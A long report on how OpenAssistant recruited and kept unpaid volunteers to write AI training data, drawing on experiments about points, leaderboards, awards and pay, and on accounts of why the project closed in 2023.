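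Participation depended on access as well as motivation. Volunteers at first needed a Discord account to sign in, but Discord is unavailable or little used in some countries. When the organisers added Google sign-in, registrations jumped, including from several countries that had not been represented before. The Discord requirement had presumably stopped some people who would have contributed. The Burmese group withdrew because of the civil war, so no change to the website would have kept it.

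### Publicity and bursts of joining

OpenAssistant attracted people in bursts, which Kilcher and colleagues linked to YouTube videos about the project. GitHub's list of trending projects is another record of public attention, and Star History's *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant* lists the 28 days on which the project appeared among those written in Python.

| Days on the list | Best place | What was happening |
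|---|---|---|
| 26–31 December 2022 | 1 | The code repository was about two weeks old |
| 26–31 January 2023 | 2 | Volunteers had recently begun writing data |
| 5–8 February | 1 | The founders appealed for contributors on 5 February |
| 6, 15 and 21 March | 10 | Collection continued |
| 8–10 April | 8 | The period covered by the first dataset was ending |
| 18–20 April | 2 | The team had released its dataset and models on 15 April |
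| 15 May | 20 | Collection continued |
| 26 October and 7 November | 18 | Kilcher had announced the closure on 24 October |

The project was on the list for four days from the date of the founders' appeal and for three days shortly after the April release. It appeared once in May and not again until the closure. Interest among programmers had evidently faded by the summer. This is only indirect evidence about the volunteers, because people can endorse a project on GitHub without writing answers for it, and volunteers don't need a GitHub account to contribute answers.

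The languages in the dataset are better evidence that publicity brought in contributors. In their acknowledgements, Kilcher and colleagues thank Carlos Santana for widely promoting the data collection website to Spanish speakers. Spanish accounts for about 28 percent of the messages, nearly as much as the 33 languages other than English and Spanish combined. Spanish would have been prominent anyway because it has hundreds of millions of speakers, but that alone does not explain why it was so far ahead of other widely spoken languages.

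The public data would allow a closer look, because each message in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face has a contributor's identifier and a creation time. One prompt, a request for a short introduction to monopsony (a market with a single buyer), was created on the afternoon of 5 February, the day of the appeal. It received ten thumbs-up votes, and one volunteer declined to reply to it.

A researcher could use these two columns to group the writers by the week they first contributed and count how many wrote again in each later week. Comparing people who arrived just after a popular video with people who arrived in a quiet week would show whether publicity brings in volunteers who stay. Kilcher and colleagues' charts of the community's growth do not show this, because a Discord group can keep growing while its earlier members stop contributing.

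Such an analysis would still miss much of the activity. The first dataset ends on 12 April, so it covers about three months of collection and none of the summer. It includes identifiers only for the people who wrote messages, and it records votes and labels as totals. So a volunteer who stopped writing in February but reviewed other people's answers every day until April would appear to have left in February.

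## What experiments show about rewards and unpaid work

OpenAssistant and Aya gave points to everyone, so researchers cannot tell from their records what volunteers would have done without points. Researchers can measure the effect of a reward by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. The closest experiments of this kind involved people who tagged pictures, rated films or edited Wikipedia. Changes on the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow provide further evidence, though they were not randomly assigned.

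### How a reward can reduce motivation

According to crowding-out theory, people may do less work after a reward stops than if they had never received one.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this idea in 1973 on 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out during free play without offering a reward. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 percent of their time drawing, compared with 17 percent for those who had received nothing and 18 percent for those who had received a surprise certificate. Judges also rated the pictures drawn for the promised certificate slightly lower than the others.

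The certificate alone did no harm, since the children who received it as a surprise kept drawing. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, give two explanations for why the promise mattered. Under self-perception theory, people infer their motives from what they have done, so children who drew to get a certificate conclude that the certificate was their reason for drawing. Under self-determination theory, people need to feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do, and a promised reward can reduce that sense of control by making a free choice feel like an obligation.

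Self-determination theory also predicts when rewards should help. Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation* that feedback strengthens intrinsic motivation if people take it as information about how well they are doing, and weakens it if they take it as pressure. One volunteer might see a score of 4,000 points as evidence of getting better at explaining things, while another might see it as a quota.

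Crowding out also requires that people be interested in the task to begin with. Many OpenAssistant users enjoyed replying as the assistant, so points could have made them enjoy it less. Checking other people's messages for spam was probably less enjoyable, so points had less enjoyment to reduce.

### Points, levels and leaderboards in image tagging

Mekler and colleagues ran their experiment online with 273 people from a university's list of study volunteers. Participants saw 15 abstract paintings for five seconds each and typed words, or tags, describing the emotional content of each. The researchers told them the tags would help improve the sorting of images by emotion.

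The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the site. The plain version had no game elements. In the points version, every tag earned 100 points. The leaderboard version also ranked participants against four invented competitors, without telling them that the competitors weren't real. Participants overtook these competitors one at a time, at 10, 30, 60 and 100 tags. In the levels version, participants reached a new level at each of the same four thresholds, with no competitors.

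The table combines two personality groups that the researchers reported separately. Two people rated how well the tags fitted the paintings on a scale from 1 to 3, and participants answered a questionnaire about their intrinsic motivation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | People | Tags per person | Tag quality | Intrinsic motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 75 | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
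| Leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |
| Levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |

Participants with points wrote 19 percent more tags than those with the plain version, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Those with levels wrote 35 percent more than the plain group, and those with the leaderboard wrote 39 percent more. The small difference between levels and the leaderboard could have been due to chance, so having a threshold to reach seems to have mattered more than having rivals.

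Tag quality and intrinsic motivation did not differ reliably between the versions. Mekler and colleagues conclude that the game elements worked as extrinsic rewards, which made people do more without making them like the task more. They suggest several reasons why the points did not make people feel more competent. Participants could not tell how many tags counted as a good performance, the task was hardly challenging, and the site gave every tag the same score whether or not it suited the painting.

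The experiment gives better evidence of how points affect the amount of tagging than of whether they crowd out motivation. The researchers measured motivation immediately after the task, whereas Lepper and his colleagues came back a week or more later, when the reward was no longer offered. Nobody checked whether Mekler's participants would return to tag more paintings without points. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a change of about half a point on the motivation scale. The whole study took participants about 22 minutes, and Mekler and colleagues caution that game elements may work only while they are new.

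In all four versions, people who wrote more tags tended to write worse ones, with a correlation of −0.38. This fits a 2014 meta-analysis by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, which Mekler and colleagues cite. It found that incentives strongly predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation was more closely associated with the quality of their effort.

Gamification had better results in another experiment. *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification* summarises work by Feyisetan and colleagues in which points, badges, leaderboards and levels reduced the cost of image labelling and improved its accuracy. However, the participants were paid and may have had less interest in the task to begin with.

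### Telling people how much others do

A leaderboard shows volunteers how much the most active people do. *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper and colleagues, 2009) tested the effect of telling people how much a typical user does. The experiment took place on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films based on its users' ratings. A rating improves recommendations for the person who gives it and also helps everyone else.

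In June 2005, researchers invited 1,966 users of a film-rating site to take part in an experiment, and 398 agreed. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and emailed each person a newsletter. People in the first group learned how many films they had rated and the median for users who had joined at about the same time. Those in the second, a control group, received a fact about their own ratings, such as how many of the films were comedies. Those in the third received a score for how much they gained from the site after subtracting their time and effort, along with the average score.

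Among the people who learned the median, those below it rated 530 percent more films in the month after than in the month before. Those near the median rated 290 percent more, and those above it rated 62 percent fewer. The researchers had predicted the rise below the median and the fall above it, because people often move towards what they believe is normal. They had expected no change near the median. Most of the increase there came from people slightly below it.

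Very active users often have a quieter month after a busy one, and any email from a website can remind people to visit. To account for these effects, Chen and colleagues compared each set of users with similar users in the control group. The rise among users below the median was significantly larger than in the control group, but the fall among those above it was not (p = 0.41). The study therefore gives good evidence that comparison with the median encouraged less active users, but little evidence that it discouraged the most active ones.

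The percentages also make the effect look larger than it was. Among active users who learned the median, the average distance between a person's lifetime total and the median shrank from 354.5 ratings to 347.9, or about 2 percent. Rating a popular film took a typical user nine seconds, so people could rate several times as many films without spending much more time.

When the newsletter's gain score told MovieLens users that they were getting more out of the site than most, they mainly turned to activities that helped others. These included rating obscure films and correcting the film database, which took about 90 seconds per entry and which some users found boring. OpenAssistant also had trouble getting people to do less popular tasks, and tried to solve this with points.

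All the participants had rated at least 30 films and agreed to join a study. Chen and colleagues note that their results apply to getting more work from active users, not to attracting new ones. They followed participants for only a month, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted.

### Awards on Wikipedia and streaks on GitHub

Wikipedia's editors can thank each other with a barnstar, a small picture posted on the recipient's page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave barnstars to randomly chosen editors among the most productive 1 percent. The award raised their productivity by 60 percent compared with a control group. Recipients were also six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other editors, so those later awards may have prompted some of their later work.

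The effect of barnstars depended on how active an editor already was. In a follow-up, *No Praise Without Effort* (2014), the same two sociologists gave them to editors with different levels of activity. Only the highly productive editors did more work afterwards, and less active editors who received an award were less likely to stay. Perhaps they took the thanks as a natural place to stop, or found praise for a few edits unconvincing.

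In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), the economist Jana Gallus found a better result among beginners. She randomly chose which of about 4,000 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia received a symbolic award. The award increased the share still active the next month by about 20 percent, and some of the effect lasted for a year. Most recipients used pseudonyms, so the award could hardly have helped their careers. Gallus suggests that it made them identify more with the community.

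Contributors can plan to earn points, but these awards came as a surprise, like the certificates that did no harm in the drawing experiment. An award from another person also shows that somebody noticed the work, which an automatic total does not. A project that announced a barnstar for every hundredth answer would lose both advantages.

In May 2016, GitHub removed a reward without warning when it stopped showing on profiles how many days in a row a programmer had contributed. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs compared activity before and after the change in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (2021), and found that programmers abandoned long streaks and worked less at weekends. Days with exactly one contribution also became rarer, so some people had probably been making token contributions to keep their streaks going.

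The change affected everyone at once, so there was no control group, but its suddenness makes other explanations less likely. The streak counters had influenced when people worked and had apparently led to some work of little value. OpenAssistant's software also recorded streaks. A volunteer who wanted to keep a streak going would have had good reason to write a quick prompt and put off writing a long answer.

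### Paid and unpaid people on the same site

None of these experiments compared unpaid people with paid ones, but *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) did. The study used Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors in the United States and Canada that anyone can edit. Between 11 March and 25 April 2023, the researchers recruited 115 workers through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid them 8, 12 or 16 dollars an hour. In the same period, 2,723 ordinary visitors used the spreadsheet without pay. The researchers checked 681 edits by hand, about half from each group.

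| Information about the professor | Correct, unpaid (%) | Correct, paid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| University | 98 | 98 |
| Full name | 98 | 94 |
| Source of doctorate | 98 | 79 |
| Research area | 96 | 63 |
| Year of joining the university | 94 | 50 |
| Source of bachelor's degree | 87 | 78 |
| All edits, including added and deleted rows | 96 | 76 |

The unpaid visitors were 1.9 times as accurate as the paid workers on the year a professor joined, which often takes a search through several web pages to find. They were 1.5 times as accurate on the research area, which takes some knowledge of the field to identify. Paid workers sometimes confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, or copied the wrong year from a professor's website. The two groups did equally well on the university, which the paid workers' instructions had given them.

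Higher pay did not bring better work. Workers were 79 percent accurate at 8 dollars an hour, 76 percent at 12 and 73 percent at 16, differences small enough to be due to chance. But even this comparison does not isolate the effect of pay, because workers knew the rate when they chose their task, and survey respondents in the 8-dollar group reported slightly more knowledge of computer science than those paid more.

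The comparison between paid and unpaid people has a more serious weakness, because the two groups selected themselves and did different work. Paid workers had to add a professor who was missing from the spreadsheet, which meant finding six pieces of information whether or not they already knew any of them. Unpaid visitors could correct a single cell, so someone who noticed the wrong starting year for their own supervisor could fix it in seconds.

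Both groups together made 1,048 edits, so at least 1,675 of the 2,723 unpaid visitors changed nothing. The 96 percent accuracy is for the minority who chose to edit something they probably knew about. That choice could explain the whole gap, even if pay had no effect on how hard anyone tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection and add that visitors are likely to be computer scientists who benefit from accurate data.

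The researchers also ran a choice experiment with 121 people, some of them paid workers and others unpaid contributors. Each person chose 20 times between two imaginary tasks, which differed in pay, length, difficulty, who was asking and four other respects. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each feature affected a task's appeal. Among unpaid contributors, offering no pay lowered a task's appeal by 10.7 points, while a possible benefit to their peers or community raised it by 8.0 and a request from a friend raised it by 4.7. Pay mattered most to the paid workers, while unpaid contributors cared most about whether a task looked interesting, ethical or helpful.

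In both groups, contributors whose edits were all correct cared less about pay than the others did. Unpaid contributors with a perfect record particularly disliked the idea of doing a task with an AI and particularly liked the idea of doing one with other people. Both groups disliked tasks that offered reputation points as the incentive.

That dislike is compatible with the image-tagging experiment, where people with points did more. Mekler and colleagues measured what people did once they had started, while Wallace and colleagues asked which task people would start. Someone may find a points system off-putting and still try to reach the next level after starting the task.

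### Whether paying for data makes it worse

Santy and colleagues go further than the Drafty study, arguing that reliance on pay is damaging the human data that developers use to train AI. Companies split large jobs into tasks that take seconds and pay workers for each one. The pay weakens any interest workers had in the task, and the splitting hides what the work is for. Workers start to hurry, companies respond with more pay and tighter control, and workers then focus even more on efficiency. They can save time by using language models, which customers have trouble detecting.

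Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between a third and nearly half of the crowd workers on one summarising task had used a language model to do it. Santy and colleagues contrast paid crowd workers with people on Wikipedia and Reddit, who write without pay because they find it meaningful or sociable. They recommend using rewards sparingly and designing places where people produce useful data while doing something they already want to do. Arena works similarly, giving people free access to AI models in return for votes on the models' answers.

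But Wikipedia and a crowd-work site differ in much more than pay. Wikipedia's editors choose their subjects, see the finished article and get to know one another. OpenAssistant is a useful test of the argument because it split the work into small steps, like a crowd-work site, but did not pay for them. Some of its volunteers still pasted in answers from ChatGPT, so the absence of pay did not prevent this shortcut, though points may have given people a reason to take it.

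Santy and colleagues also define good data as natural data, which records how people behave when no artificial rules or rewards steer them. This definition favours unpaid websites. Answers written to train an assistant are less natural because their writers have to follow rules about tone and opinions. A spontaneous Reddit reply might be more natural but a worse training example.

Pay can also improve work, and Santy and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased effort. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho and colleagues randomly offered some paid workers a bonus for good results. The bonus improved quality on some tasks but not others, and they concluded that it helps only when people can do better by trying harder. Mason and Watts, in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), found that higher rates made people do more tasks but not do them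 better. But *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification* cites two studies in which money reduced the quality of solutions. The evidence does not support a general rule that pay spoils data, and what the payment depends on matters a great deal.

Santy and colleagues find games the most promising alternative. In the ESP Game of 2004, two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. Thousands of people played for fun and produced millions of image labels, which helped start Google's image search. Later games collected drawings, everyday facts, and conversations in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

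The ESP Game checked quality by having two players who could not communicate agree on a word, which people rarely do unless the word describes the picture. This check does not work for long answers, because two good explanations of photosynthesis will have few sentences in common. A game that collected long answers would need another way to decide who had won. Other players could judge the answers, as volunteers did in OpenAssistant, but somebody would then have to read everything.

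Santy and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning researchers seldom know how to design an enjoyable game, and that the data developers need may not come from play that people enjoy. Rewards that appeal in one culture may put off people in another. They know of no machine-learning game that has kept collecting data over the long term, and their examples of lasting success, such as the protein-folding game Foldit, come from other sciences. The reCAPTCHA system, which makes people label pictures to prove that they are human, has lasted since 2008, but people use it because they have to and often find it annoying.

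### When ChatGPT could answer instead

Unpaid writers may also stop because a machine can now do their work. The best-studied case is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for reputation points. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that activity on the site fell by about 25 percent relative to comparable sites within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

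One study compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites for programmers, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the ChatGPT of the time was less useful. A general loss of interest in such websites should have affected the comparison sites too. Votes on the remaining Stack Overflow posts did not change noticeably, so ChatGPT had not replaced only the worst questions. Posting on Stack Overflow fell among experienced users as well as newcomers.

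In *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow, especially on topics where ChatGPT gave good answers. They found no such decline in Reddit's communities for programmers, and suggested that social ties had protected them. People go to Stack Overflow mainly for a solution, while many go to Reddit partly for conversation. This explanation fits the accounts of companionship in Aya, but Stack Overflow and Reddit differ in many other ways, and a friendly forum might still decline later.

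Santy and colleagues describe Stack Overflow users who changed or deleted their own posts because they did not want companies to profit from training AI on them. The site responded with bans, which led to a boycott. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew from the start that their answers would train an AI and that anyone could use the data, so they had less reason to feel cheated.

Someone who asks ChatGPT about an error message no longer needs Stack Overflow, which leaves fewer questions for others to answer. OpenAssistant's volunteers were in a different position, because the project opened two months after ChatGPT's release and had more prompts than it could use. A better chatbot would not have reduced the supply of questions, but it could have made volunteers wonder why they were spending an evening on an answer that a machine could write in seconds.

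### From short tasks to long answers

Writing a good assistant reply takes far longer than anything participants in these experiments did for points. The gains of 19 to 39 percent in image tagging are therefore most relevant to OpenAssistant's short tasks, such as reviewing messages, ranking replies and writing prompts. Reviewing and ranking made up most of the work in a finished conversation tree, so even a modest gain there would have been useful.

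The time needed to write a reply could seriously deter volunteers. In the Drafty choice experiment, unpaid contributors gave a 15-minute task a score of 2.5, a 30-minute task −2.0 and a 60-minute task −9.1. For those with a perfect record, Wallace and colleagues' model predicted that 15 percent would choose an unpaid half-hour task over the group's ideal task, which was short and paid, and that none would choose an unpaid hour-long one. The tasks were hypothetical and concerned contributing data in general, and some people enjoy researching a difficult answer. Still, a project would probably lose fewer writers if it let them save a draft, or divided the research and the writing between two people.

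The benefit of letting people choose their subject should carry over well to writing answers for an assistant. Drafty's visitors were accurate largely because they could edit what they knew and ignore the rest, and an uninformed writer can make even more mistakes in a long answer. OpenAssistant let volunteers skip a prompt, but offered them tasks of random types and did not match questions to expertise. Doing so, for example by sending chemistry questions to chemists, might have improved the answers more than any change to the leaderboard.

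Surprise awards are also promising, because a small group of volunteers wrote much of OpenAssistant's data and the barnstars worked best on Wikipedia's most productive editors. It is less clear that an award would improve each answer, because productivity on Wikipedia includes many small corrections, and an editor can make more of those without writing anything longer or better.

The results provide the least evidence about OpenAssistant's points system. Mekler and colleagues gave points for every tag, whereas OpenAssistant withheld part of the reward until other volunteers had reviewed and ranked the reply. The bonus experiments with paid workers give some reason to think that rewarding quality would help, since a writer who tries harder can usually produce a better answer, but those workers received money, not points. A future project could test the system by hiding points from a random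 half of its new volunteers, then comparing the two halves on how highly others ranked their replies and how many were still writing two months later.

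## How OpenAssistant ended, according to the people involved

OpenAssistant's organisers said they closed the project because running the website and moderating contributions took more effort than they could justify, the founders had other work, and too few qualified volunteers were willing to take over. Other participants blamed lost interest, the difficulty of raising money or poor leadership. Cheap synthetic data may also have contributed to the closure, but the organisers did not mention it in their explanations.

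### From the April release to the last message

In April 2023 the team was still planning to expand. On release day, Stanley listed several next steps: fine-tuning more open models on the volunteers' data, connecting the assistant to other services, collecting more conversations, and preparing text to pretrain a model from scratch.

The launch drew heavy traffic. A post on LAION's project blog joked that YouTube was on fire with videos about the assistant, "almost as much as our servers". Ten days after the release, Hugging Face opened HuggingChat, a free public chatbot running on an OpenAssistant model, according to The Decoder's *HuggingChat is an open-source alternative to ChatGPT*.

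The team kept training models over the summer. By autumn, some followers were complaining that they no longer knew what was happening. Kilcher posted a notice in the project's Discord announcements channel on 28 September and announced the closure in a video on 24 October. According to *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Willison's summary of the video, the organisers declared victory because other teams had used the dataset in their own training. They also admitted that they could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

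A closing post followed on 25 October. The notice at the top of the project's code page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, links to the post, thanks the contributors and describes OpenAssistant as completed. Volunteers could still write for almost two weeks after the post.

The table sets these events beside the releases of some other open models.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Volunteers write the earliest messages in the dataset |
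| 13 March | Stanford researchers release Alpaca |
| 30 March | A group of university researchers releases Vicuna |
| 15 April | OpenAssistant releases its first dataset and models |
| 25 April | Hugging Face opens HuggingChat |
| Late May | An institute in Abu Dhabi releases Falcon 40B |
| 18 July | Meta releases Llama 2 |
| 27 September | The French company Mistral releases Mistral 7B |
| 28 September | Kilcher posts a notice on Discord |
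| 24 October | Kilcher announces the closure |
| 5 November | Volunteers write the last messages in the dataset |

### What the team released and what it switched off

The team uploaded its last release, a larger dataset called oasst2, in about December, judging by the file history of OpenAssistant's *oasst2*. According to OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the dataset contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 conversation trees. The 13,854 finished trees contain 135,174 of those messages.

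In the later months, the number of finished trees grew by roughly a quarter from Kilcher and colleagues' earlier count, and the number of messages in them grew by nearly half, although the two counts may follow slightly different rules.

The balance of languages improved slightly in oasst2, where English and Spanish make up 64 percent of all messages, down from 71 percent in the first dataset. Russian and Chinese became the third and fourth largest languages among the finished trees. Slovak grew from 19 messages to 410, but none of those messages belongs to a finished tree.

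LAION lists OpenAssistant models built on Llama 2, the original LLaMA, Falcon, Pythia and StableLM, as well as reward models and models trained by reinforcement learning. All remained available for download after the project ended, along with three datasets of its conversations.

The organisers shut down the public chatbot. For a hackathon that autumn, loleg (2023, *Open Assistant*) wanted to use it to think up challenges, but had to use HuggingChat instead, which by then ran on Llama 2. Anyone with suitable hardware could still run an OpenAssistant model, but people with only a web browser had to use another service.

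### The dispute over communication

The angriest public argument about the project began before Kilcher's video, with a post on the project's GitHub page titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*. In it, JuliaBonita accused the organisers of failing as leaders. JuliaBonita considered lack of money a secondary problem, because supporters give money and time to leaders who explain their difficulties, set out a realistic plan and report on progress. JuliaBonita argued that the organisers' silence had encouraged rumours about their intentions and would make people hesitate to donate time to other open AI projects.

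A contributor called andrewm4894 agreed that communication had been poor but objected to the tone of the post. The contributor wrote that the reality was likely "much more boring": such projects are expensive and hard to fund, people have jobs and lives, and almost everyone involved was a volunteer. The contributor also asked how the accusations would make those who had put a lot of time into the work feel, and considered the 28 September notice good enough but would have liked another update since then.

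JuliaBonita replied that probably fewer than 1 percent of the people who cared about OpenAssistant used its Discord server, and that important news should go on the website's front page. That figure is a guess, but the organisers had already acknowledged the same limitation when they announced their survey on Discord.

After the closure, a team member wrote in the discussion that the "core problem" was that all the founders had other obligations, such as jobs, companies and other projects. The project also lacked qualified volunteers who wanted to contribute or continue managing it. The team member invited JuliaBonita to contact them on Discord if interested in reviving it.

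This explanation makes the silence easier to understand, since organisers with too little time to run a project may also have too little time to write about it. But it does not fully answer the criticism. Some of the volunteers, or people in the much larger audience, may have been able to take over, and they could only have offered if they knew the project needed them. The organisers might have found successors by communicating better, though those successors would have had just as much work to do.

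### Too few writers or too few maintainers

The team member was describing a shortage of maintainers, who fix the software, run the servers, moderate and make decisions. A popular video can bring in thousands of annotators in a week to write, review or rank messages, but few of them will know how to repair a database or want to deal with spam every evening.

Ecosyste.ms counts 2,893 changes to OpenAssistant's code by 326 people. The most active person made only about 13 percent of them, so the project did not depend on a single programmer. But someone can correct one line of code without wanting to manage a public service, so the number of past contributors is a poor guide to how many would take charge.

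The project's records show some signs of neglect. LAION's *Pull requests*, a list of proposed changes to the code, includes an automatic update proposed on 28 August 2023 that was still pending in January 2024 or later. This is weak evidence, because healthy projects also leave minor updates pending, and after October nobody had much reason to accept this one.

Some of the unresolved faults affected annotators directly. LAION's *Issues*, the list of open problem reports, includes one from 24 July about the website again asking for replies to messages that already had them. In another, from 2 August, a volunteer who tried to reply got an error stating that the message above was not complete. If nobody fixes such faults, annotators waste their effort and may leave, so a shortage of maintainers can cause a shortage of annotators.

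Annotators were also becoming scarce. The first dataset grew by about 1,900 messages a day over 86 days. The final dataset contains 47,141 more messages from a further 207 days, or about 230 a day, roughly an eighth of the earlier pace. These are net figures, so they miss any messages the team removed between the two releases, but removals are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The unfinished trees suggest that the project lacked people to review prompts and write replies, though volunteers had nearly kept up with ranking. When collection stopped, 4,319 opening prompts were still in review and 3,102 trees were still growing, while only 20 were waiting for rankings. Another 44,550 prompts remained in the lottery.

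Kilcher acknowledged the decline on the Super Data Science podcast episode *SDS 733* (2023), published on 21 November but evidently recorded while collection was still running. He said the early months had been a special time when people were enthusiastic enough to build such a dataset, and the team had tried to make the most of it. Since then, he said, "interest has waned" and people had moved on.

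On 28 October, camsdixon1 wrote in another GitHub post that OpenAssistant ended mainly because interest had faded. A large part of the contributors, camsdixon1 said, had lost interest and left after doing a great deal of work, so it made sense to stop and leave the project as a template for others. The post gives no figures and does not distinguish between people who wrote answers and people who wrote code, and camsdixon1 does not appear to have been speaking for the organisers.

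The project therefore had both shortages by the autumn. In their accounts, the organisers give more weight to the shortage of maintainers, which also better explains why the project closed completely. A site with 230 new messages a day could have continued as a small project if somebody had been willing to maintain it.

### Collecting data and running a chatbot

"Infrastructure" covered two services with very different costs. The data collection site stored and displayed text, which takes little computing power. All 208,584 messages in oasst2 fit into a 75-megabyte compressed file. Most of the burden of collection fell on people, since moderators had to deal with spam and abuse and programmers had to keep the tasks working.

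The chatbot needed much more powerful machines, because a model does billions of calculations for every word it writes. The team's largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At the usual two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end consumer graphics card of the time had 24 gigabytes. Every new user added to the cost, including those who never wrote or reviewed anything for the dataset.

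Sponsors paid for much of this. Kilcher told Super Data Science that Hugging Face's support had been especially important once the team wanted the public to try its models. But relying on sponsors was risky because, as another participant in the GitHub dispute pointed out, people who cannot run a model on their own computers depend on whoever controls the servers.

The chatbot helped somewhat with data collection, because users could rate each answer with a thumbs up or down and potential volunteers could see what their work would produce. But the organisers could have closed the chatbot and kept the much cheaper collection site, particularly as HuggingChat already offered free access to open models. They stopped both, which suggests that computing costs were not the only reason. The project would still have needed moderation and management even if a sponsor had paid for all the graphics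 cards.

### Whether synthetic data ended the project

Synthetic data might have made OpenAssistant seem unnecessary. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna's developers used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Both groups got their data cheaply and in far less time than OpenAssistant's volunteers needed.

No organiser gave this as a reason in the explanations above. Kilcher told Super Data Science that when OpenAssistant began, some people had thought of using ChatGPT to create data, but he did not connect this with the project's decline. He also said that open-source work had "become harder" since giant companies and government-backed universities had joined in. He was answering a question about how to encourage open models in general, and his concern was competition from large organisations.

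The dates do not support a simple version of the hypothesis. Alpaca and Vicuna both appeared before OpenAssistant's first release, and the team continued for seven months after Alpaca. The two models' restrictive licences may have reduced their effect. KDnuggets' *Open Assistant* (2023) praised Vicuna's results in April but objected that such models could not be used commercially, and presented OpenAssistant as an alternative.

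Llama 2 was a more serious rival, because Meta allowed most companies to use it commercially and offered a version already trained to chat. Meta still relied on people for much of the data, collecting more than a million human comparisons to train the chat version. If Llama 2 made volunteers feel less needed, it was because a rich company was offering a free product.

The organisers' training choices are better evidence for the hypothesis. Developers were already adding Alpaca and Vicuna data to their code around the April launch, according to LAION's *Releases*. Later that year, the team trained its 70-billion-parameter model in two stages, according to OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Llama2 70B SFT v10*. The first used 793,569 examples, most of them synthetic. The second used 11,441 examples from the volunteers' conversations, keeping only the highest-ranked replies.

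The volunteers' work thus made up 1.4 percent of the examples. The developers trained the model on it three times and on the other material once, so it accounted for about 4 percent of the training. A team that uses volunteer data this way needs a modest number of excellent answers and has less reason to collect hundreds of thousands more. But the developers saved the human answers for a final "polishing" stage, so they had not concluded that synthetic data could replace them entirely.

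Synthetic data may also have discouraged volunteers, which would fit the fall in contributions after April. But the fall also came after OpenAssistant's own launch, when people who had joined to help build an assistant had one to use. Cheap synthetic data probably weakened the case for continuing, but the evidence for this is indirect, whereas the organisers said they lacked time and people.

### Whether OpenAssistant was completed

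Kilcher titled the video *OpenAssistant is Completed*, which implies that the project had achieved its aims. The team had published several aims against which to check this. Most of the aims in the table come from the project's code page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, but the aim of preparing text for pretraining comes from Stanley.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect more than 50,000 demonstrations | Achieved by April |
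| Have volunteers rank answers written by the model | Changed: volunteers ranked one another's answers |
| Train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback | Achieved |
| Connect the assistant to other services | Partly achieved: the chatbot had plugins by August |
| Make the assistant small enough for consumer hardware | Achieved for the smaller models only |
| Prepare text for pretraining a new model | Not among the final releases |
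| Give everyone access to a great assistant | Achieved briefly at best: the public chatbot closed |

The argument that OpenAssistant completed its work depends on the dataset. Kilcher told Super Data Science that the dataset was the project's main success and would outlast it, because anyone could now train a model but few could gather thousands of people to write the training data. The team also published its models and code, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* entry lists the training data for both the Pythia base model and the finished assistant as public. Another group could therefore inspect or repeat the method, which is what camsdixon1 meant by a template.

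JuliaBonita rejected the idea that OpenAssistant had only ever been a dataset project, and the team's own statements support this objection. The team promised "a revolution" on the website's front page and said on the code page that it would not stop at replicating ChatGPT. It planned an assistant that could do research and useful work, and that anyone could adapt. JuliaBonita added that downloadable models were little comfort to most followers because few people had the equipment to run them.

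Hardware was less of an obstacle for the smaller models. A 12-billion-parameter version based on Pythia needs about 12 gigabytes of memory if a user compresses each parameter to one byte, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. One participant in the GitHub dispute had an 11-gigabyte card and thought that was far more than the average person owned.

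The organisers also had no planned end point. They intended to keep collecting answers and training better models in repeated rounds, whereas Aya's team counted down to a deadline that its volunteers could see. The OpenAssistant team member who described a "core problem" was explaining why the work could not continue, which is hard to reconcile with a planned completion. The project produced an open dataset, which thousands of people could contribute to in spare minutes, but failed to maintain an open assistant, which needed a few people to look after it every day.

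## What volunteer, paid and machine-written answers cost

In 2023, a language model could write 10,000 answers for a few hundred dollars, while people needed thousands of hours to write and check that many. OpenAssistant spent little money on its answers because volunteers donated a great deal of time. The model's advantage shrinks when someone has to check every answer carefully, especially in expert subjects and rare languages.

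### How a model writes training data

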